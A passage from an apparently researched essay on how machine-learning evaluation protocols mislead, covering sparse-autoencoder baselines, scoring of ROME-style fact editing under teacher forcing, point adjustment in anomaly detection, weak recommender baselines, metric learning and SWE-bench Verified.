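| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They compare trained SAEs with whichever baseline does best on each metric. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but neither comes close on every metric. Random guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so with one latent the soft-frozen SAE loses more than a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons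 on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. Probing depends only on when latents are active, and the frozen-decoder SAE still learns that. The soft-frozen SAE has room to learn features as well. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given true feature's direction to within 0.8 is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can pick up part of a feature without reaching it. Suppose $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

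$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

A stricter version is better evidence for their argument. It requires a latent to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, which limits its similarity to such a feature to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

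Some of the near-ties on editing come from how the test is scored. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance, but it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so neither did much better than an edit that does nothing.

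High scores on these metrics are therefore poor evidence of learned features unless a frozen baseline scores much lower. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three baselines. This would roughly quadruple the training compute, which was about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE.

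### The precedent of saliency maps

Julius Adebayo and colleagues had published a similar check in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps passed this test, but maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They still traced the outlines of objects, which is why they had looked convincing.

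Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the tool used to explain it. Interpretability researchers have used randomised models as a check several times. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with random weights and found many single-token features but few others they could interpret. Conmy and colleagues tested circuit searches on networks with shuffled weights. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper, but Korznikov and colleagues do not, although their title echoes it.

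No study covered here explains why the check didn't become routine, but several reasons are plausible. Authors tend to run the tests that come with a benchmark, and none of SAEBench's eight metrics is a control of this kind. The check's results can also be hard to interpret, because even a random network passes on information about its input, and an SAE may find real structure in that information. Finally, authors have little incentive to run a control that can weaken their results but rarely makes them look more impressive.

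### Who reported the negative results

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, offered a social explanation in 2026. In Potts's view, the field had rushed into SAEs after the Golden Gate demonstration without much experimental support, and most negative evaluations made little difference until influential SAE researchers began expressing doubts. Potts thought opinion then turned against SAEs more sharply than the evidence justified. Potts has a stake in the question, since AxBench was one of those negative evaluations and Potts also works on rival methods.

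SAE researchers gave other reasons for their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic properties. Smith and colleagues later wrote that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if they might transform the rest of interpretability. They gave up that hope, at least for the near term, because of their own probing results, negative results from other groups (including AxBench), known flaws such as feature absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. They considered no single negative result decisive, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour and finding faults in data.

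Their account only partly matches Potts's. AxBench helped change the insiders' plans, but only together with several other results. There was also little negative evidence to ignore before 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. Potts has a stronger case about the lack of positive evidence, having warned in August 2024 that no record of successes justified focusing on SAEs alone.

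The timing makes it hard to tell whether researchers were persuaded by the evidence or by the people reporting it. AxBench appeared in January 2025, the probing study in February and Google DeepMind's announcement in March. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team worked on the last two.

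## How success at editing facts came to be scored

Researchers who edit facts in language models also inherited their evaluation protocol, much of it from an interpretability study. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. To test their answer, they overwrote facts in the model's weights using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, but later researchers treated it as a way to correct models and used the paper's tests to rank competing editing methods.

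### How ROME finds and replaces a fact

Meng and colleagues located facts with a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the activations from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those activations carry information about the fact.

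Across 1,000 prompts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name raised this average by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

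ROME rewrites one of those layers. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table that turns a key $k$, which represents the subject, into a value that represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then change the weights so that the Space Needle's key $k_*$ produces it:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

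The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's usual keys and helps to limit damage to other facts, but an edit can still affect similar subjects. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, the key is (1, 0), its current value is (2, 1) and the new value is (0, 3). ROME then adds (−2, 2) to the first column of $W$. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but the value for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 0.6 × (−2, 2) = (−1.2, 1.2).

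### The scores on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues began with zsRE, a 2017 set of questions and answers that Nicola De Cao and colleagues had adapted for editing in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021). Meng's group measured efficacy (accuracy on the edited question), paraphrase accuracy (on a reworded version) and specificity (on an unrelated question). Other papers call these reliability, generalization and locality.

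ROME scored 99.8% on efficacy, but ordinary fine-tuning scored 99.6%. Specificity barely distinguished the methods either, with every score between 23.2% and 24.9%. It was measured on a random sample of unrelated questions, which an edit was unlikely to affect.

The researchers therefore built CounterFact, a harder set of 21,919 false statements. Its main scores compare the probabilities of two answers, the new false one and the old true one:

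- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the old answer is still more probable.

On CounterFact, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL scored 100.0 for efficacy, 87.9 for paraphrases and 40.4 for neighborhood prompts, while ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4. The harmonic mean was 65.1 for fine-tuning and 89.2 for ROME, so CounterFact separated two methods that had tied on zsRE.

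These scores compare only two words, as the IOI check does with "Mary" and "John". If "Paris" has a probability of 2%, "Seattle" 1% and some other word 50%, the edit counts as a success even though the model would write neither city. Meng and colleagues also reported the average difference between the two probabilities, which was 97.9 points for ROME. For KnowledgeEditor, the method of De Cao and colleagues, it was only 33.9 points despite an efficacy score of 84.3.

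Fifteen volunteers also compared texts written by edited models. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from a restricted form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, a loss the automatic scores had missed.

### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had pointed to, and they took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

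In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for individual facts, using 652 that the language model GPT-J already completed correctly. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

If the original inference were right, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds more information about that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

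ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was also a poor guide for other editing methods and other measures of success. It helped most when the model was trained to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt like the one used in tracing, and even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

This result doesn't invalidate ROME's scores, but it removes much of the support for the conclusion Meng and colleagues drew from them. A successful edit shows that a layer can be made to produce a fact, not that the layer already stored it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so a successful edit at one of them is weak evidence about where the model had stored the fact. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing still shows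 where activations carry information, but that this is a different question from where to change the weights.

Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applies ROME at the default layer in *EasyEdit* (2023), a widely used model-editing toolkit.

### How teacher forcing gives away part of the answer

When a language model writes freely, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Under teacher forcing, a standard training technique, the model instead receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Many editing researchers also use teacher forcing for testing. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), they append the correct answer to the question, and the model predicts every answer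 token in a single run.

Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and treat each word as one token. Writing freely, the model answers "Albert Einstein", which is wrong from the first token. Under teacher forcing, the result is different:

| Text the model sees after the question | Its prediction | Correct token | Credit |
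|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Albert | Wilhelm | 0 |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

The model scores 2/3, or 67%, for an answer it would never have written. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, gives the formula for an answer of $m$ tokens:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_t = y_t\right]$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the model's most probable token after the question and the correct tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. The test also supplies the answer's length, because scoring stops after token $m$.

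An unedited model can do surprisingly well on such a test. Before any editing, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scores 36.8% on zsRE in *UltraEdit* (2025), which uses the standard accuracy score. It scores 2–3% in *CrispEdit* (2026), where it answers freely and another model judges the answer. The two studies used different numbers of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the 36.8% is probably credit for tokens that are easy to guess once the model is given the start of the answer.

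### Testing edited models on ordinary questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods under conditions closer to normal use. They put an instruction before each question, let the model write freely until it reached a normal stopping point, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets.

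For single edits, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9% under the realistic one. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions weren't the main cause.

To find the causes, the researchers changed parts of the test separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. In the table of their results, each row adds one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. WISE and GRACE keep edits in a separate memory.

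| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Model writes freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| Judge replaces token matching | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Output not cut at the correct length | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

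For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from no longer cutting the output at the correct length, although Yang and colleagues single out teacher forcing in their abstract. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, FT-M's score did not fall when teacher forcing was removed, but it fell from 1.000 to 0.202 when the output was also no longer cut at the correct length.

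Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it, which the judge's instructions count as wrong. A user could reasonably complain about the repetition, but a researcher who wants to know whether the edit inserted the fact might call it a success. Other continuations were plainly wrong, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example of an edited model that starts from the new fact, then retracts it and answers from its old knowledge. Cutting the output early can hide such a retraction.

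The ranking of methods also changed. Yang and colleagues tested three models on three datasets. In all nine combinations, GRACE scored higher than ROME under the usual test and more than 50 points lower under the realistic one. FT-M came first or tied for first in all nine under the usual test, but in only three under the realistic one.

Readers could have spotted GRACE's weakness earlier, because it never exceeded 42.1% on reworded questions even under the usual test. WISE's scores under that test showed no such weakness. With Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, WISE's score on the edited questions fell from 99.8% under the usual test to 21.6% under the realistic one, and its score on reworded questions fell from 87.7% to 12.2%.

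The ranking was more stable when the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. FT-M, WISE and GRACE ranked first, second and third on QAEdit under both tests, for all three models. Average success under the realistic test was only 9.3%. FT-M reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

### What later papers use, and why

Several later papers have moved at least partly towards scoring edits on text the model writes freely. Besides the papers already mentioned, the table covers *MetaKE* (2026), *HoReN* (2026), *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026).

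| Paper | How it scores edits | Reason or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| *UltraEdit* | Standard accuracy, plus a judge on zsRE only | Earlier work; judging is expensive |
| *CrispEdit* | Free writing and a judge, with teacher-forced scores in an appendix | Teacher forcing overestimates performance; old scores "for completeness" |
| *MetaKE* | Standard zsRE and CounterFact criteria | "directly comparable to prior work" |
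| *HoReN* | Free writing to the correct length, with credit per token | An earlier evaluation framework |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Free writing of limited length, which must contain the answer | One test has to suit two types of model |
| *KLOD* | Teacher forcing, with credit per token | The "traditional" protocol in EasyEdit |
| *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* | Both teacher forcing and free writing | Teacher forcing overestimates usability |

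Apart from the general incentives to copy a test, reusing one lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran ROME on zsRE and got a reliability of 0.962, close to the 0.925 reported for EasyEdit, which gave some assurance that the software was being used correctly. This is a reason to report the old score, but only alongside a realistic one.

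Teacher forcing also takes little compute. *PRISM* (2026), which isn't about editing, found that scoring the correct answers to 256 maths problems took 8.9 seconds, while letting the model write its own took 556.7. But the model wrote about 209 tokens per problem, and answers in editing tests are much shorter. In the benchmark released with UltraEdit, 88% of answers have at most three tokens, so letting the model write its own answer, stopped at the correct length, would add little compute.

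It costs more to let the model write until it stops and then use another model to judge the result. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that such tests often allow 512 tokens for answers that typically have fewer than five. *SAKE* (2025), a study of editing audio models, reduces the expense of judging by using the judge only for answers that don't exactly match the reference. The judge agreed with people on about 98% of 210 sampled answers.

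The standard score can also rank the wrong method first. On zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLEdit beats UltraEdit by 84.7% to 82.0% on UltraEdit's standard score, but UltraEdit leads by 32.7% to 17.1% on the judge's score.

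## Similar episodes elsewhere in machine learning

Teacher forcing inflates an edited model's score by supplying part of the answer. For years, researchers who build fault detectors for servers, spacecraft and water plants relied on a scoring rule that inflates a detector's score in much the same way. Standard comparisons have also misled researchers in recommender systems, metric learning and automated programming. In all four fields, people can check the right answers without looking inside a model, so these episodes help separate the harm of copying a protocol from the harm of having no answer to check it against.

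### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

An anomaly detector reads a series of measurements, such as a website's page views per minute, and scores each point in time. It raises an alarm at points that score above a threshold. Researchers compare the alarms with human labels, usually using F1, which combines precision and recall.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu et al., 2018) argued that people who run web services don't care about individual points and need only one alarm per outage, "if the delay is not too long". Metrics that reflected this preference already existed, but few researchers used them, probably because they were complicated. Xu and colleagues therefore chose a simple rule, which became known as point adjustment. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, every point in that segment counts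 as detected. Points outside the segments count as usual. They also reported how late each alarm came.

To see what the rule does, take a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous segments of 100 points each. A "detector" ignores the data and raises an alarm at random on 1% of points. On average it flags 5 of the 500 anomalous points and 95 of the 9,500 normal ones. With $TP$ for anomalous points flagged, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for anomalous points missed,

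$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{10}{10 + 95 + 495} \approx 0.02$$

Under point adjustment, a single lucky alarm wins the whole segment. The chance that a segment of 100 points gets at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$$

so the detector gets credit for 0.634 × 500 = 317 anomalous points on average. It still has 95 false alarms and now misses 183 points:

$$F_1 = \frac{634}{634 + 95 + 183} \approx 0.70$$

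The rule can also rank random alarms above a useful detector. Suppose the detector flags half the points in three of the five segments and never raises a false alarm.

| Detector | Plain F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms on 1% of points | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Random alarms on 2% of points | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Careful detector | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The rule inflates scores more when anomalous segments are long. If the 500 anomalous points form one segment instead of five, random alarms on 1% of points score 0.91. In the three datasets that Xu and colleagues used, anomalies made up between 0.4% and 1.5% of the points. Later authors applied the rule to datasets such as SWaT, recordings from a water-treatment test plant, where anomalies make up 12% of the points and come in a few long stretches.

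Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) that, with point adjustment, random scores beat every published method they listed on four of five datasets and reached 0.969 on SWaT. They proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector above would need 20 alarms in a segment where it averages one, so its score would fall back to about 0.02.

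Three years later, *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more methods. SMD is a dataset of server measurements. PCA here is a simple linear method that learns the main directions of variation in normal data and flags points that don't fit them. GDN and Anomaly Transformer are deep networks, and MERLIN searches for unusual stretches of a time series.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | SMD, adjusted | SMD, plain |
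|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.923 | 0.426 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.886 | 0.384 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.921 | 0.572 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.929 | 0.526 |

MERLIN did no better on SWaT than flagging every point, which would give a plain F1 of about 0.22. MERLIN was designed for single series and SWaT has 51 sensors, which may explain the poor result, but point adjustment hid it completely. On plain F1, the linear method came first on both datasets. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the deep ones, and these scored almost as well. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, against 0.810 for GDN itself.

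Plain F1 scores don't show which detector is best either. Sarfraz and colleagues think researchers should stop using SWaT because its data are unreliable. They also disliked choosing each method's threshold on the test data, but did so to follow the published protocol.

### Five years after the exposure

Researchers have been slow to give up point adjustment. In 2024 Sarfraz and colleagues complained that almost all recent deep-learning methods still relied on it, often without clearly saying so. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* makes the same complaint about work on foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many series. In February 2026, *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* still used two adjusted scores, "following prior work", and cited Xu and colleagues among the precedents.

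One of those two scores restores Xu and colleagues' condition about delay by counting a detection only if the alarm comes within a set number of points. How much this helps depends on the number. A limit of 7 points, which the paper uses for one dataset, would cut the random detector's score in the example above from 0.70 to about 0.1. A limit of 150, which it uses for another, would leave that score unchanged, because each segment in the example has only 100 points.

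Other papers report old and new scores together. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) gives plain F1, adjusted F1, and the area under the curve of PA%K scores for K from 0 to 100, and warns that adjusted F1 can overestimate performance. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (October 2026) still "strongly advise[s] against" the adjusted score in benchmarks. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* says that nobody yet knows which detectors perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

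Until recently, it was unclear whether the replacements were any better, because most of the evidence for each new metric came from the people who had proposed it. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them independently by running detectors with no skill on 250 series and counting how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. The test also covered the common bad practice of trying several random seeds and reporting only the best result. In the table, affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms near an anomaly. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, modified to tolerate small timing errors.

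| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the replacement metrics hold up reasonably well when a random detector gets a single attempt, but two of the four in the table fail badly when it gets many. Lyu attributes the gap between the two VUS scores to how much each can vary by chance. Each series contains a single anomaly, so the ROC area of a random detector averages 0.5 but varies widely, and the best of many tries can be high. The precision-recall area stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34%, so repeated tries raise it little. The real detectors in this test were six fairly simple ones, and random scores would beat stronger detectors less often.

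The recovery score for circuits is also an area under the ROC curve, but it doesn't have this weakness when the reference is large. The IOI reference has over a thousand edges, so a random ranking would typically score within 0.01 of 0.5, and the best of 41 random rankings would score only about 0.52. Chance scores vary much more on a compiled model with only a handful of correct edges.

### Copied baselines in recommender systems

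A recommender system predicts which films or products a person will like. Researchers test it by hiding some of each user's past choices or ratings and checking how well the system predicts the hidden ones. These answers come from the users, so they don't depend on any earlier paper's theory of how recommendation works, but the comparisons still went wrong because of the baselines.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network recommendation methods from leading conferences. The researchers could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Six often lost to simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked. The seventh beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear one. The study doesn't show how good the other 11 methods were.

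Weak baselines can make a field appear to progress when it hasn't, because a weak method can become the next paper's baseline. In a hypothetical example, an old method scores 80 with careful tuning and 60 with poor settings. One group runs it with the poor settings and reports that its new method beats it by 70 to 60. A second group compares its own method only with the first group's and wins by 75 to 70. Both groups report their results truthfully, but the newest method scores 5 points lower than the old one did with careful tuning.

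Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) found a real case of this kind in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. They worked with MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings, and with matrix factorisation, an older method that describes each user $u$ and each film $i$ by a short list of numbers and predicts the rating from their product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i$$

Papers had reported an average error of about 0.82 for Bayesian matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and got about 0.76, slightly better than the best reported result for any newer method. For five years, papers had compared new methods with baseline figures that were far too weak.

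They contrasted this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for better film predictions. Contestants took years to get good results from simple methods, but they had a reason to try because any improvement moved them up a public leaderboard. An author who runs an old method only as a baseline has the opposite incentive, since a well-tuned baseline makes the new method look worse.

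Recommender research also inherited a scoring shortcut. Ranking every product for every user takes a lot of computing, so many researchers ranked the product the user had chosen against only about 100 random others. Krichene and Rendle (2020) showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* that this shortcut can reverse which of two methods scores higher. Suppose a shop has 10,000 products. Method A always ranks the right one 100th, while method B ranks it first for half the users and 5,000th for the rest. If the system shows each user ten products, B succeeds half the time and A never does. But a sample of 100 random products will include only about one of the 99 that A ranks above the right one, so A puts the right product in the top ten almost every time, while B still does so only half the time.

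The criticism had limited effect on how researchers report their baselines. In a larger study two years later, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods they could reproduce. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner!*, found that much of the current literature barely documented baseline tuning, and showed that any method can outperform baselines that have not been tuned.

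### Metric learning under equal conditions

In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. The usual test checks whether a photograph's nearest neighbour shows the same species, using species that weren't in the training data. Papers published over four years claimed large gains on this test, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods.

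Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) checked those gains in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. They found that many authors had given new methods a better network, or more outputs per image, than older methods had used. Many had also tuned their methods on the test data. Musgrave and colleagues therefore trained old and new methods with the same network and number of outputs, tuned each one automatically in the same way, and kept the test images out of the tuning.

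The gains from newer training objectives nearly disappeared. Contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006, reached about 68% on a standard set of bird photographs, level with the best of the newer methods. A 2016 paper had reported 26% for it, and later authors copied that figure into their own tables. Much of the difference comes from the better network, which scored about 51% before any metric learning. This is the basis of the criticism that readers had credited the new training objectives with improvements that came from the network.

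Earlier results had shown steady improvement from one method to the next, but under the repaired test the methods performed nearly equally well. Roth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with their own experiments, so the result doesn't depend on one team's settings. Musgrave also released a software library of many of the methods, which makes equal comparisons easier to run. Researchers kept using the same few image datasets.

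### A repaired coding benchmark that wore out

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released it in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The change succeeds if it passes the automated tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

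In 2024 OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and they marked 61% as having tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 problems and called the result SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% on these and 16% on the original set. Verified soon became a standard measure of coding ability for new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. It audited 138 problems that a model often failed and found serious faults in about 59% of them.

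The two faults reinforce each other. Suppose a developer's fix adds a function called `parse_date`, and the test calls it by that name, which the problem description never mentions. A correct solution that names the function differently fails, but a model passes if it guesses the name or has memorized the original fix from its training data. About 82 of the 500 problems had serious faults, so if the rest are sound, a model that solves everything correctly but can't guess such details would score around 84%. Near that level, a higher score may reflect memorization more than skill.

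Despite both faults, the benchmark may still have ranked models correctly. If every model had seen the same problems equally often, the scores would be too high but the order could be right. But companies choose their own training data, and outsiders can't check how often each model has seen the problems.

SWE-bench Verified differs from the other cases in how quickly one of its creators, OpenAI, dropped it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark about eighteen months after helping to build this one. Top models were by then close to the maximum score, so companies could no longer learn much about their own products from the old benchmark.

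### Evidence from across the field

Four episodes can't show how common such problems are. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined the wider pattern using records of which datasets papers had used between 2015 and 2020. Most research communities came to concentrate on fewer and fewer datasets, though natural language processing was a partial exception. Across machine learning, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

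*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect model rankings. It took the scores of more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and averaged them over different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three. Many of these models were variants of the same design, so small differences between them were probably common, and less similar models might have produced more stable rankings.

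Dehghani and colleagues also describe how some tests begin as an example in a paper about something else and become standard because an influential paper uses them. The IOI task spread this way. Dehghani and colleagues see a different danger in recommender systems, where researchers may choose their own data and settings and can fit the test to the method. Circuit discovery has both problems, since most researchers use the same tasks but choose their own ablation.

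Inherited tests can also turn out better than critics fear. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Classifiers from years of competition on the old test scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one. But those that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, so the ranking held even though the scores were wrong. ImageNet had many competing groups, labels that people could check, and a plain measure of accuracy.

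*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. It cites an earlier survey by Liao and colleagues, who found "surprisingly consistent critique" in fields from computer vision to recommender systems and metric learning, including comparisons with inadequate baselines and repeated use of the same test data. The review shows that the same faults recur, but it can't show how common they are, because Eriksson and colleagues looked for critical papers, which are seldom written about sound benchmarks.

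### Scores that repeat perfectly and still mislead

Philosophers of science have tried to say what has to be true before a benchmark score supports a wider claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow their approach from psychological testing, where an intelligence score also stands for something nobody observes directly. They write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

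where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ the additional assumptions, and $I$ the conclusion. Researchers should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a test score is that the model will do equally well on new data of the same kind. This follows if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from the data in question, and numerous enough. Exposure to SWE-bench Verified during training breaks the first condition, and tuning on test data weakens it in metric learning. Point adjustment breaks none of the three. Random alarms would score about 0.70 on the next series too, so the result generalises, but it doesn't show that the detector can find anomalies.

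A claim about other tasks needs more evidence than a claim about the benchmark itself, and a claim about a general ability needs still more. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet, where success on its photographs might be generalized to other sets of photographs and then to image classification as a whole. Both inferences are harder to justify in circuit discovery. A high recovery score on IOI supports the claim that a method recovers one published circuit. To claim that it recovers other circuits, a researcher would need more than three reference circuits found by hand, for tasks chosen because they looked tractable. A claim that the method finds mechanisms in general would also require evidence that the published circuits are the models' actual mechanisms.

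### How far the comparison with interpretability holds

The table sets the four episodes beside the three main cases from interpretability. "Groups" is a rough judgement.

| Field | Independent answer | Cost of testing again | Groups | What changed after the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Labels made by people, some of them wrong | Very low if outputs are available | Many | New metrics spread, but some 2026 papers keep the old one |
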